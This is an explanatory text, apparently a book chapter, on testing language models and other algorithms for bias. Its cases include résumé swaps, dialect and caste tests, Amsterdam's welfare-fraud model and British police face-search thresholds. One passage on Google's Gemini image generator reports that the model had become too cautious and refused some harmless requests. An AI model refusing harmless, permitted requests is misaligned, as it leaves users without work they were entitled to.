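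Results also depend on what the tester asks for. In *Before a Human Reads the Name*, Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026) made 12 versions of each of 2,484 résumés and gave them to five models, most of them old. On average, the models estimated salaries 1.0% to 2.8% higher for the male versions. Their lists of suitable jobs leaned only slightly towards management for men, so an employer that tested only those lists would have missed most of the difference. Part of the salary gap came from words like "decisive" in the male versions and "empathetic" in the female ones. With identical wording, a male name, title and pronouns still raised the estimate in three of four models told to act as an ordinary recruiter, and in one of four told to act as a senior expert.

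### Comparing answers given to different users

The tests so far concern fairness to people whom a model evaluates. *First-Person Fairness in Chatbots* (2024) calls this third-person fairness and distinguishes it from fairness to the person using the chatbot.

OpenAI reports a test of this second kind for its GPT-5.6 models. The user gives a typically male or female name, such as Brian or Ashley, and then makes a request such as "Write a fairytale." Another model, GPT-4o, rates whether the answers differ in ways that reflect harmful stereotypes. The test uses more than 600 prompts chosen to be about ten times as difficult as ordinary requests, so OpenAI divides the result by ten to estimate the rate in normal use. That factor may not hold for new models, because OpenAI picked prompts that had produced biased answers from an older one, GPT-4o-mini. The test also covers only sex, not race,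 religion or caste.

Names may be a poor way to test whether a model treats users unequally. In *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias*, Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues (2026) sent 14.8 million requests for advice on health, pay and the law to three models, including GPT-5.2. They indicated the user's race by a name, African American dialect, an earlier conversation or a direct statement, and measured how each signal changed the answers. The changes had an average correlation of 0.98 between Black and white users with the same kind of signal, but only 0.66 between different signals of the same race.

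Dialect and direct statements often produced a racial gap, while names and earlier conversations usually produced little or none. On legal questions, GPT-5.2 gave Black users more favourable answers than white users in response to some signals and less favourable answers in response to others. A bank that tests its assistant only with names could therefore miss a gap that appears when customers write in their own dialect or mention their background.

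Longer answers are harder to compare than yes-or-no answers or salary figures. *Quantifying Fairness in LLMs Beyond Tokens* (2025) compares the individual claims in each answer and tests whether answers differ more between groups than within them. For example, two explanations written for customers in group A might share 80% of their claims on average. If an explanation for a customer in A and one for a customer in B share 79% on average, the difference is probably unimportant, but if they share 60%, someone should read the explanations to see what information one group isn't getting.

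### Checking languages and dialects

Translating a question, unlike swapping a name in it, changes every word, so the tester has to compare the quality of the answers. The bank could write questions with known answers, have native speakers check the translations, and measure accuracy in each language. Suppose its assistant is right 95% of the time in English and 80% in Hausa. The ratio of the two accuracies, 0.84, would pass the four-fifths rule, but Hausa speakers would get wrong answers four times as often as English speakers.

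Anthis and colleagues note that models perform worse in languages with little digital text. They add that speakers of these languages may be less able to improve an answer by rewording the prompt.

Dialects need their own tests. In the study by Tonneau and colleagues, the effects of African American dialect on the models' answers correlated only loosely with those of other signals of the same race (0.49 on average). Some of the dialect effect may have come from the wording rather than from any association with race, but an assistant that gives a customer worse advice for either reason is a problem for that customer.

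Outside the United States, *Large Language Models Discriminate Against Speakers of German Dialects* (2025) found significant stereotyping of dialect speakers. Telling a model that someone spoke a dialect increased the bias more than showing it text in that dialect. A developer that has trained its model to be careful when users state their race can't assume the model will be as careful about dialect. *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026) compares the effect of dialect with that of a direct statement of identity for Black, white and Singaporean users, which could help to separate the two. Other testers could use the same design with groups from their own country.

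### Testing for local stereotypes and caste

Many stereotype tests include questions that no one could answer from the information given. In one, a man with a new briefcase and a man in a wheelchair enter a lawyer's office, and the model must choose which of them couldn't understand the discussion. The right answer is that there isn't enough information. *Intersectional Fairness in Large Language Models* (2026) found that most models now give this answer so often that few other answers remain to compare. A good score is therefore weak evidence of how a model would write a story or a reference letter.

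Translating an American test won't fix this. Wang points out that calling a Black person "articulate" can be a subtle insult, but people are unlikely to hear an insult when the word describes someone from another disadvantaged group. A test for India needs stereotypes that Indians recognise, including those about caste and occupation. The Indian audits described earlier provide starting categories.

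A name test in India should vary surnames, since these can reveal caste. The tester could use several surnames for each caste while keeping the first name and the rest of the application the same. Local people should check what the surnames suggest, because this varies by state.

*Can AI Judge You?* (2026) tested hiring with Indian names, using 80 versions of each résumé. It found no overall difference in scores between names, though some combinations of model and job may still produce one. It also shows why testers should record scores as well as decisions. The models weighted required qualifications unequally in their scores in 39 of 56 combinations of job and model, but in their yes-or-no decisions in only 15. A small penalty for a surname could similarly lower scores without changing many decisions in the test, then change more decisions if the bank sets a different threshold.

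### When groups should get different answers

Swap tests usually count any difference between groups as bias. *Fairness through Difference Awareness* (Wang, Phan and colleagues, 2025) found that 32 of 37 earlier fairness tests for language models rewarded a model for ignoring group differences. But these differences sometimes matter. In the United States, for example, a shop that bans headwear can refuse to let an employee wear a baseball cap, but it may have to make an exception for a hijab. If an Indian bank offers a loan scheme only to women, its assistant should mention it to women who ask about credit.

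Wang and colleagues wrote 16,000 multiple-choice questions to test both skills. In half of them, the right answer distinguishes between two groups, and in the other half it treats them alike. Difference awareness is the share of the first half where the model picks the right group. Contextual awareness measures whether the model makes distinctions only where it should. If a model picks the right group in 600 of 1,000 questions where the difference matters, and wrongly picks a group in 200 of 1,000 where it doesn't, then

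$$\text{difference awareness} = \frac{600}{1000} = 0.60, \qquad \text{contextual awareness} = \frac{600}{600 + 200} = 0.75.$$

A model that always distinguished between groups, and always picked the right group when there was one, would score 1 on the first measure but 0.5 on the second.

The researchers tested ten models in late 2024. The two that did best on older fairness tests, GPT-4o and Gemma-2 9b, scored at least 0.95 on those tests but rarely above 0.75 on the new ones. More capable models had better contextual awareness but not better difference awareness. Instructions to avoid bias nearly always reduced difference awareness, even on questions of fact. A model might correctly answer that women were overrepresented in an occupation and then deny it when told to be fair. Instructions to pay more attention to differences led models to make distinctions where there should be none.

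Newer models may do better. Half of the eight question sets are specifically about the United States. Four of the sets also depend on disputed value judgments, such as whether employers should try harder to recruit Black management analysts. Wang and colleagues therefore advise against averaging all eight scores and let users choose the sets that fit their purpose. A company working in several countries would have to write new questions about each country's laws and customs.

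Google's Gemini image generator failed in public because it ignored such differences. In February 2024, users found that it drew Black Nazi soldiers and Black Vikings, and apparently refused to draw white people (Gizmodo, 2024). Google stopped it from making images of people about three weeks after launching the feature. In *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better*, Raghavan (2024) explained on Google's behalf that the company had tuned the system to show a range of people because users all over the world might ask for a picture of football players. The tuning didn't allow for requests where a range was clearly wrong. The model had also become too cautious and refused some harmless requests.

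The original aim was reasonable. A request for "a doctor" doesn't specify a race or sex, so the system needs some default. Anthis and colleagues describe a similar debate about searches for "CEO", where the results could show equal numbers of men and women or match the proportions in the user's country. Base rates can't settle that choice. But history largely determines how a German soldier in 1943 should look, and a request for a white vet specifies the vet's race. Google could have found the problem by testing open requests alongside ones constrained by history or the user's wording. Outsiders couldn't easily diagnose it because they lacked information about how the system turned a request into a picture.

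Some current systems treat groups differently on purpose. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes stricter rules for users whom the company knows or predicts to be under 18, including a ban on romantic role-play. Whether a user is under 18 is a yes-or-no question with a true answer, so the usual error rates apply to the prediction. A false positive restricts an adult, and a false negative leaves a teenager without protection. The company could compare both rates across countries and languages, even though it can't calculate them for the chatbot's answers in general.

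### Corrections, and who can make them

A general model involves at least two companies, a developer that trains it and a deployer that puts it to a particular use. Each can make corrections that the other can't.

| Correction | Who can make it | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Change the training data | Developer | Removing information that other uses need |
| Preference training | Developer | Copying the raters' values, or overcorrecting |
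| System instructions | Deployer, on top of the developer's defaults | Failing in realistic cases, or hiding real differences |
| Locale-specific behaviour | Developer and deployer | Treating everyone in a country alike |
| Limits on use | Both | Users ignoring the limits |

Only the developer can do much about weak performance in a language, usually by training on better text in that language. Developers also filter training text for quality, and Anthis and colleagues warn that these filters may exclude some groups' writing more than others'. In preference training, people or another model compare answers, and the developer trains the model towards the preferred ones. Gao and colleagues suspect that preference training caused the shift from favouring white names to favouring Black ones, but they didn't test this. A developer with users in many countries should at least recruit raters from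 those countries.

System instructions are text that a company places before the user's request. They are easy to add, but a general instruction to be unbiased is unreliable. Keita and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Karvonen and Marks in which simple anti-bias instructions failed once the researchers added realistic details about the job, and interview rates differed by up to 12 percentage points in favour of Black and female candidates. The bank would do better to write and test specific rules, such as never inferring income from a name and always mentioning schemes for which a customer qualifies.

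Wang and colleagues suggest letting the model look up factual differences in reliable documents and offering the user several answers when a request is ambiguous. For example, Google's translation service gives both "he is a doctor" and "she is a doctor" for a Turkish sentence that doesn't specify sex.

Locale-specific behaviour works best for facts such as lending law or the age of majority, which the deployer can supply and keep up to date. It works less well for assumptions about people. A migrant may need advice about her new country's law in the language of the country she left, so the assistant should ask what she needs instead of guessing from her name.

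The surest way to prevent a chatbot from making unfair decisions is to bar it from making decisions at all. A developer can forbid certain uses in its terms, but the deployer knows how its staff use the answers. The bank could let its assistant explain loans but not recommend who gets one.

Each company should be responsible for what it controls. The developer should test the model across languages and groups, and Anthis and colleagues want companies to share information about real prompts and answers with outside researchers. The deployer should test the finished product, because Young and Matthews got very different results across models and settings. A contract may not protect either company. Gao and colleagues report that in June 2026 a federal judge in California ordered Workday, which sells screening software to employers, to face claims that its algorithms discriminated by race, sex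 and age. The ruling doesn't decide whether Workday discriminated.

### When the model screens applicants

When the bank uses a language model to decide on loans, most of the lending method applies again, because there is a decision, an outcome, a population in each country and a base rate for each group. *LLMs on Trial* (2025) tested 16 models as judges. Because the models had a defined decision to make, the study could measure whether their errors were larger for some groups, as well as whether their answers were inconsistent or biased. Almost all the models had substantial problems, although most of those tested were small or medium-sized and lacked the reasoning abilities of newer ones.

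Suppose the language model makes the same decisions as the lender's original model. If names don't affect those decisions, a swap test will find no gap, even though the approval rates are still 56% for group A and 38% for group B. The bank therefore needs both a swap test, to check for disparate treatment, and a comparison of approval rates, to check for disparate impact. If giving group B's applicants names typical of group A raised their approval rate from 38% to 41%, names would account for 3 of the 18 percentage points between the groups.

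*Counterfactual Bias Testing for Application Tracking System* (2026) explains that standard fairness software needs recorded outcomes and real applicants. Its method generates résumés that differ in one trait at a time, so an employer can use it before anyone has applied. The bank could run the same test with invented loan applications, then calculate group rates once it has real applications. It should calculate these rates separately for each country and type of loan, because pooling hid many failures in the Stanford audit of hiring tools.

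A few parts of the method need changing. A language model's rating of 4 out of 5 is not a probability of repayment, so the bank has to measure how often people with that rating repay in each country. If the bank rents the model from another company, it usually can't reweigh the training data or add a fairness constraint, but it can still change the threshold within the legal limits described earlier.

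The bank could also use the language model only to extract facts from documents, such as income and rent payments, and pass them to a simpler model that the bank trains itself. It could then apply any of the earlier corrections to the simpler model. It would still have to check that the language model extracts these facts equally well in every language, because a good borrower could be denied a loan if the model overlooks a rent payment.

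## Testing on live cases and monitoring after launch

A model that passes its tests on past records can still treat people unfairly once staff start using it. New applicants may differ from those in the records, and staff may trust the output more than expected. Things went wrong at this stage with two public systems, a model that chose welfare applications for investigation in Amsterdam and the software British police use to search a national database of faces.

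### The design of Smart Check

In Amsterdam, a caseworker decides whether to send a welfare application to investigators, who can demand bank statements or visit the applicant's home unannounced. More than half of these investigations find nothing wrong. In 2019 the city began designing a model, Smart Check, to take over the caseworker's first screening. Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) reports that the city hoped to investigate fewer people, keep up to 125 residents out of debt collection and save €2.4 million a year.

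Amsterdam trained its welfare fraud model on 3,400 past investigations. The model used 15 facts about each applicant, such as assets and earlier benefits, but not sex, nationality, age or postcode, and it flagged every application that scored above 0.56. The city gave journalists its code and let them design tests, which it ran on the real data. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* presents the results and points out two weaknesses in the training data. Staff relied partly on opinion to decide which cases were worth investigating. They had also labelled more than half of the training cases as worth investigating, although caseworkers normally flagged only about 7% of people.

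The city consulted a council of welfare recipients and advocates, and dropped age and some other variables after the council objected. In March 2022 the council argued that screening every applicant was disproportionate when only about 3% of applications were fraudulent. It asked the city to stop altogether, but the city continued.

The city wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly, so it chose to equalise the number of people wrongly flagged as a share of each whole group. It decided against comparing how often a flag was wrong, the counterpart of predictive parity, because it thought that measure was about the model's efficiency rather than its effect on vulnerable people. The first model gave these results:

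| | Non-Dutch applicants | Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 53.04% | 34.58% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of the whole group | 17.68% | 13.70% |
| False positive rate | 43.88% | 25.86% |
| Wrong among those flagged | 33.33% | 39.60% |

Non-Dutch applicants did worse on every measure except the last. As with COMPAS, each group could point to a figure that showed bias against it.

The figures imply that about 60% of the non-Dutch applicants and 47% of the Dutch ones really were worth investigating. This matters because the city's measure depends on the base rate $p$:

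$$\frac{\text{people wrongly flagged}}{\text{everyone in the group}} = (1-p) \times \text{FPR}.$$

It therefore allows a higher false positive rate in a group with a higher base rate. If the city had cut the non-Dutch share to 13.7% to match the Dutch share, a non-Dutch applicant whose papers were in order would still have had a 34% chance of being flagged, compared with 26% for a Dutch applicant. The measure is easier to calculate, though, because the city would only have to check the flagged applications, whereas the false positive rate also requires knowing how many of the others were in order.

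### The correction and the pilot

In May 2022 the city ran the first model on about a year of recent applications. Experts rechecked the applications it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. People with a non-Western nationality were almost twice as likely to be wrongly flagged as those with a Western one, and men were 14% more likely than women. The city also examined its caseworkers' decisions and found the opposite pattern, in that they wrongly flagged women and Dutch nationals more often.

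Engineers reweighted the training records by nationality and outcome, and the gap between Western and non-Western applicants almost disappeared. In internal tests the new model was also 20% more accurate than caseworkers. But the engineers had corrected only for nationality. The gap between men and women remained, and the gap in false positive rates between full-time parents and other applicants grew.

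In 2023 the city tried the corrected model on nearly 1,600 real applications. The Algorithm Register's *Researchworthiness*, the city's own description of the system, dates the pilot to April through July, while Lighthouse Reports dates it to June through August. One official checked whether each flagged application needed investigating, another investigated it, and a third made the final decision.

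The bias reversed, with women 22% more likely than men to be wrongly flagged, and Dutch applicants more likely than non-Dutch ones. The model also increased the number of investigations and was no better than caseworkers at finding applications that needed investigating. In November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the city official in charge of social affairs, ended the project. The city estimated that it had cost about €500,000, plus €35,000 for the consultancy Deloitte.

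### What caused the reversal

Over half the training cases were worth investigating, a far larger share than among ordinary applicants, and in the pilot the model produced many more false positives relative to false negatives than before. Lighthouse Reports infers that the threshold was too low, which is a likely explanation for the extra investigations. The city could have fixed that by raising the threshold, but a low threshold would not explain why the errors moved from one set of groups to another.

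The explanations for this are only conjectures. The reweighing may have been too strong for the 2023 applicants, or those applicants may have differed from earlier ones in ways that affected their scores. Staff may also have judged borderline cases differently once their decisions had consequences.

Chance could also have contributed to the difference. Suppose half of the 1,600 applicants were women. If the model wrongly flagged 10% of the men, a 22% higher rate for women would be 12.2%. The 2.2-point gap would have a margin of error of about 3.1 points, so it could easily be due to chance. If the model wrongly flagged 20% of the men and 24.4% of the women, the gap would be 4.4 points with a margin of error of 4.1 points, which is barely statistically significant.

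A city in this position can narrow down the causes by running the original model on the pilot's applications. If the original also wrongly flags Dutch applicants more often, the reweighing probably isn't the cause. The city needs careful records to make this comparison. When Amsterdam reran parts of its analysis for the journalists, it couldn't reproduce how it had split the data into training and test sets.

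### Reducing one gap need not widen another

After the reweighing, the gap in how often flags were wrong grew substantially. Lighthouse Reports concludes that when base rates differ, reducing bias by one definition "will always result in increased bias according to another definition." That claim is stronger than the impossibility proofs, which show only that the gaps can't all be zero. A designer who starts with large gaps can often reduce several of them together by making predictions more accurate.

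For example, suppose 600 of 1,000 non-Dutch applicants and 470 of 1,000 Dutch applicants are worth investigating. Suppose also that a better model correctly flags 320 non-Dutch and 260 Dutch applicants, and wrongly flags 80 non-Dutch and 70 Dutch applicants.

| Gap between the groups | First model | Better model |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 18.5 points | 7.0 points |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of the whole group | 4.0 points | 1.0 point |
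| False positive rate | 18.0 points | 6.8 points |
| Wrong among those flagged | 6.3 points | 1.2 points |

Every gap is smaller, although the base rates haven't changed. The better model also finds slightly more of the applications worth investigating and wrongly flags about half as many people. Amsterdam faced a trade-off because reweighing the same records added no new information about applicants. A city that believed the trade-off was unavoidable would have no reason to look for new information.

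### The British police face search

British police can compare a security camera or phone picture of an unknown person with about 19 million photographs of people in custody. The software returns the closest matches above a similarity threshold. The Home Office's *Summary* (2025) reports around 25,000 searches a month. It describes the results as intelligence, not evidence, and states that a trained operator and then an investigating officer must check them.

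The government commissioned a test of this software, which is made by Cognitec. The National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) describes searches of a database of about 180,000 custody photographs, using pictures of 401 volunteers. In 3,914 of the searches, the volunteer had no photograph in the database, so anyone the software returned was a false match. The table shows how often these searches returned a false match at each threshold, for each group of volunteers.

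| False matches | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.80 | 0.85 | 0.90 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 32.6% | 13.1% | 2.7% | 0.2% | 0.0% |
| Asian women | 48.0% | 20.9% | 3.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Asian men | 38.6% | 15.8% | 5.3% | 0.4% | 0.0% |
| Black women | 71.6% | 38.5% | 9.9% | 1.2% | 0.0% |
| Black men | 26.8% | 6.2% | 0.4% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| White women | 14.9% | 3.2% | 0.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| White men | 8.4% | 1.6% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

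In another 3,513 searches the database did contain the volunteer. The next table shows how often the software returned the right person.

| Right person returned | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.80 | 0.85 | 0.90 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 99.8% | 99.5% | 99.0% | 97.4% | 91.9% |
| Asian women | 100.0% | 100.0% | 99.2% | 98.8% | 96.9% |
| Asian men | 100.0% | 100.0% | 99.6% | 99.6% | 99.0% |
| Black women | 99.7% | 99.5% | 99.4% | 98.0% | 90.1% |
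| Black men | 99.9% | 99.5% | 98.9% | 95.3% | 83.0% |
| White women | 99.5% | 98.9% | 98.6% | 96.8% | 92.1% |
| White men | 99.8% | 99.3% | 98.8% | 97.0% | 90.5% |

At a threshold of 0.80, false matches were almost 100 times as common in searches for Black women as in searches for white women, a gap of 10 percentage points. At 0.70, they were only about five times as common, but the gap was 57 points. A higher threshold can therefore increase the ratio while reducing false matches in every group. The figures for small groups are also uncertain. The test included 60 Black women, so their 9.9% false match rate at 0.80 has a margin of error of about 5 points. At 0.85, the remaining differences were too small to test for significance, but this doesn't prove that the groups' true rates are equal.

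A false match directly harms someone in the database, who may become a suspect, rather than the person in the search picture. The two are usually of the same sex and ethnicity, so who is harmed depends on whom the police search for as well as on the software. The laboratory estimates that if searches followed the pattern of arrests, Black women would make up 9% of the top-ranked false matches at a threshold of 0.70, and Asian men 27%. By its figures, these groups account for only about 1% and 7% of arrests among the ethnic groups it tested.

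The software doesn't cause all such imbalances. Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026) mentions a different kind of search in South Wales, in which officers choose whose face to check. Ethnic-minority people were 24% of those selected in 2025, compared with about 7% of the population.

### The higher threshold and its reversal

Police chiefs learned of the bias in September 2024 and ordered a higher threshold for a possible match. In *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*, Wilding and Boffey describe internal documents showing that this cut the share of searches returning a possible match from 56% to 14%. Forces complained that they were losing leads, and the police chiefs reversed the order the following month.

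At 25,000 searches a month, that fall would mean about 10,500 fewer searches with a possible match. The two percentages don't show how many of the lost matches were correct. In the laboratory test, raising the threshold from 0.80 to 0.90 lowered the rate of correct matches by only about 7 percentage points, but the volunteers' pictures were mostly clear. The police could lose many more correct matches with blurred pictures from security cameras. They could have estimated this loss by checking a few hundred of the searches that produced a match only at the lower threshold and counting the correct matches in each group.

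The Home Office and the police chiefs refused to tell Wilding and Boffey which threshold forces now use. But the Home Office says that at the operational setting, the software finds the right person in over 99% of searches where that person is in the database. In the laboratory's test, that rate corresponds to a threshold of about 0.80 or lower, where the racial gaps are clear.

In November 2026 the police inspectorate for England and Wales reported on these searches. According to Bot Mutiny, the inspectors found that:

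- some investigators didn't know that a match was intelligence and not evidence;
- some made too few further checks, and in a small number of cases this led to inappropriate action;
- the software was still more likely to wrongly flag people from ethnic minorities;
- some users submitted blurred pictures or pictures with several faces;
- forces had kept custody photographs that they should have deleted.

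CaraComp's *Facial recognition technology* (2026), an article from a company that sells face-comparison software, adds that officers didn't always record their searches.

### The case for policing and the case for civil liberties

The police argue that a missed match can leave a dangerous person free. The Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026) credits facial recognition with helping to catch thousands of dangerous criminals every year. The searches can also identify missing or dead people. In 2025 the inspectorate itself urged forces to "fully exploit" the technology and to search the database before closing an investigation, according to Biometric Update's *UK police urged to increase use of FRT*. On this view, a false match does little harm because officers can discard it, but a missed match deprives them of a lead. By November 2025 forces had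 reported no wrongful arrests from these searches.

Civil-liberties groups answer that each mistake harms an innocent person, who may never learn why the police came. Jasleen Chaggar of the campaign group Big Brother Watch warns that innocent people could face arrest for crimes in towns they have never visited. Pete Fussey, who formerly reviewed the London police's use of facial recognition, calls convenience "a weak argument for overriding fundamental rights". Even the APCC, which represents elected police and crime commissioners, said the lack of known harm was "more by luck than design". In June 2026 digital rights groups sent the government a joint letter setting out the minimum protections they want in a new law (Computer Weekly, *Civil society*, 2026).

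The police have a strong argument for using the software, but a weaker one for using a low threshold in every case. They rely on human checking as a safeguard, but the laboratory did not test it and inspectors found it inadequate. The absence of reported wrongful arrests is not very reassuring, because officers don't record every search. A low threshold is easier to defend for finding a missing child than for finding a shoplifter, so the police could set the threshold according to the seriousness of the case, without treating ethnic groups differently.

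The government now plans new laws and an independent watchdog. It has also bought a replacement algorithm, which the Home Office says can be used at settings with no significant variation between groups. Trials were due in early 2026.

### Trials without consequences

The lender should begin as Amsterdam did, by running the new model on live applications while the existing process makes the decisions. It should also measure the existing process at the same time, because otherwise it won't know whether the model is an improvement.

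This trial should include a random sample of the cases the model does not select. Amsterdam's experts rechecked only flagged applications, so they could count wrongful flags but not missed cases. The lender can use the small experimental loans described earlier as this sample. In countries with few applicants, the trial may have to run for many months to produce conclusive results.

The lender should also decide beforehand what to divide its errors by. Bot Mutiny reports that a police trial in Western Australia scanned 1,380,882 faces and produced 122 arrests and nine incorrect alerts. That is fewer than one incorrect alert per 100,000 faces scanned. If each arrest came from a separate correct alert and there were no other alerts, about 7% of alerts were wrong. The first rate matters to passers-by, while an officer deciding whether to stop someone needs the second.

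A trial without consequences can't show how staff will react to the model. To find out, the lender needs to test staff and the model together, for example by giving loan officers applications with known outcomes and comparing their decisions with and without the score.

### A limited pilot

A pilot affects real people, so the lender should limit how many people the model could harm and how badly. The lender could start in a few branches, with small loans and quick appeals to someone who hasn't seen the score. Randomly assigning applications to the model or the old process would keep the comparison between them fair even if the economy changed during the pilot.

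Accounts of the Amsterdam pilot differ. Pulitzer Center describes a caseworker reviewing the same applications as the model, while Lighthouse Reports states that the model fully replaced the old screening, so the city could no longer compare the two. If Lighthouse Reports is right, the city could see that women were worse off than men but not whether they would have been better off without the model.

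The lender should also report pilot results for its whole list of groups and combinations, including those the correction did not target. Amsterdam corrected for nationality but never checked outcomes for applicants with children, who fared worse. Hans de Zwart, an informal adviser to the city, warned before the pilot that the reweighted model might still discriminate against migrant women even if it treated migrants fairly overall.

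### Stop rules

Once a project has cost years of work, its team will usually want more time. Some of Amsterdam's staff asked for another 12 months, and it took a politician outside the team to end the pilot. In Britain the forces that used the software persuaded the police chiefs to drop the safeguard. A lender can reduce this pressure by writing down its limits before launch and giving the decision to someone whose job doesn't depend on the project. Its rules for each country might look like this:

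| What the lender watches | Limit | Action |
|---|---|---|
| Gap in true positive rates | The whole confidence interval is beyond 5 points | Return to the old process |
| Any group's true positive rate | More than 2 points below the old process | Suspend the correction |
| Repayment among approved borrowers | More than 5 points below the prediction in any group | Stop new loans at the margin and recalibrate |
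| Loan officers' overrides | Half or twice the rate in the trial | Test staff and model together again |
| A family loses land after a wrongful approval | One case | Pause secured loans and investigate |

Frequent checks cause false alarms, just as testing many groups does. If the lender tests a fair model on a separate batch of cases each month at the usual 95% level, the chance of at least one alarm in a year is

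$$1 - 0.95^{12} = 46\%.$$

Requiring about 99.6% confidence each month would bring this down to 5%, but warnings would come later. It makes sense to require strong evidence before reacting to a small gap in approvals, but much less before reacting to an irreversible harm.

A stop rule also has to specify what replaces the model. Amsterdam went back to its caseworkers, whose decisions it had found biased against women and Dutch nationals. It promised a report on human bias but has postponed it several times. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who worked on Smart Check, calls the closure "a bit like no decision". Stopping was still reasonable, because the model was no better at its main task and would have added cost. But the city could have used what it had learned to retrain its caseworkers.

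### When to measure again

A model's fairness can change after launch even if the model doesn't. Suppose a recession lowers the repayment rate by 10 percentage points in both of the lender's groups, while the model still approves 80% of applicants who would repay and 20% of those who would default.

| | A before | A after | B before | B after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Would repay | 60% | 50% | 30% | 20% |
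| Approved | 56% | 50% | 38% | 32% |
| Repay among those approved | 86% | 80% | 63% | 50% |

Half of the approved borrowers in group B now default, but equalised odds still holds, so an audit of that criterion alone would miss the change. Approval rates fall immediately, long before the defaults appear, so a sudden change in approvals or in the distribution of scores should prompt a new test, even though it doesn't reveal the cause.

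New versions of the software need testing, and so do old versions that the company has left in place. Biometric Update's *UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software* reports that Cognitec's false match rate for West African women aged 65 and over, the group with the most errors, fell from 1.9% to 0.5% between 2018 and 2024. An update might have protected people in Britain while losing the police fewer leads than a higher threshold did.

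Users change their behaviour as well. Officers may trust a system more as they get used to it, or apply it to worse pictures and less serious crimes. CaraComp gives the inspectorate's count of 291,341 searches in the year to March 2026, of which 74% returned a possible match, compared with 56% before the short-lived change in 2024. The two percentages may not measure the same thing, but a rise that large is a reason to check the threshold and the error rates again.

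Testing and monitoring work only if the lender keeps records and shares the results. The ICO, Britain's data-protection regulator, complained in its *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025) that it learned of the bias only in late November 2025, more than a year after the police chiefs did. The lender should log the model version, threshold, score and final decision for every application, and send the group results to regulators without waiting for a request. In the EU it may have to delete the sensitive data between tests, so it should keep the group totals.

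### Effects that take years

Some harms appear only after a decision has changed people's lives. Liu, Dean and colleagues (2018), in *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning*, studied this with a simple model of lending. In one example, they assumed that repaying a loan raises a borrower's credit score by 75 points and defaulting lowers it by 150. A loan then improves a borrower's expected score only if the chance of repayment is above two-thirds.

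With these figures, the average changes in score for the invented lender's two groups, counting people it declines as unchanged, are

$$\text{A: } \frac{480 \times 75 - 80 \times 150}{1000} = +24 \qquad\qquad \text{B: } \frac{240 \times 75 - 140 \times 150}{1000} = -3.$$

The lender satisfies equalised odds, yet the gap between the groups' average scores grows by 27 points. Group B may then find it harder to borrow from any lender.

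Demographic parity could make this worse. To match group A's approval rate, the lender would have to approve 560 people in group B instead of 380. Even if those 560 included all 300 who would repay, the other 260 would default, and the group's average score would fall by 16.5 points. If better records let the lender keep the 240 group B loans that would be repaid and cut defaults from 140 to 40, the average would rise by 12 points.

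Liu and colleagues prove that lending to more people in a group can raise its average score up to a point, after which further loans lower it. A fairness criterion helps when the lender has been too cautious and does harm when it pushes lending past that point. They also find that the criteria are more likely to help when the lender's data understate a group's ability to repay. Their model covers only one round of loans, and a credit score is a narrow measure of welfare, since a borrower might default and still have a business that supports her family.

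The lender can look for such effects in its own pilot. If it randomly assigned applications to the old and new processes, it can compare the two groups' credit scores, debts and income a year or two later, with the applicants' permission. It should follow the people it refused as well as those it approved, since some of them may have turned to a moneylender after being refused.
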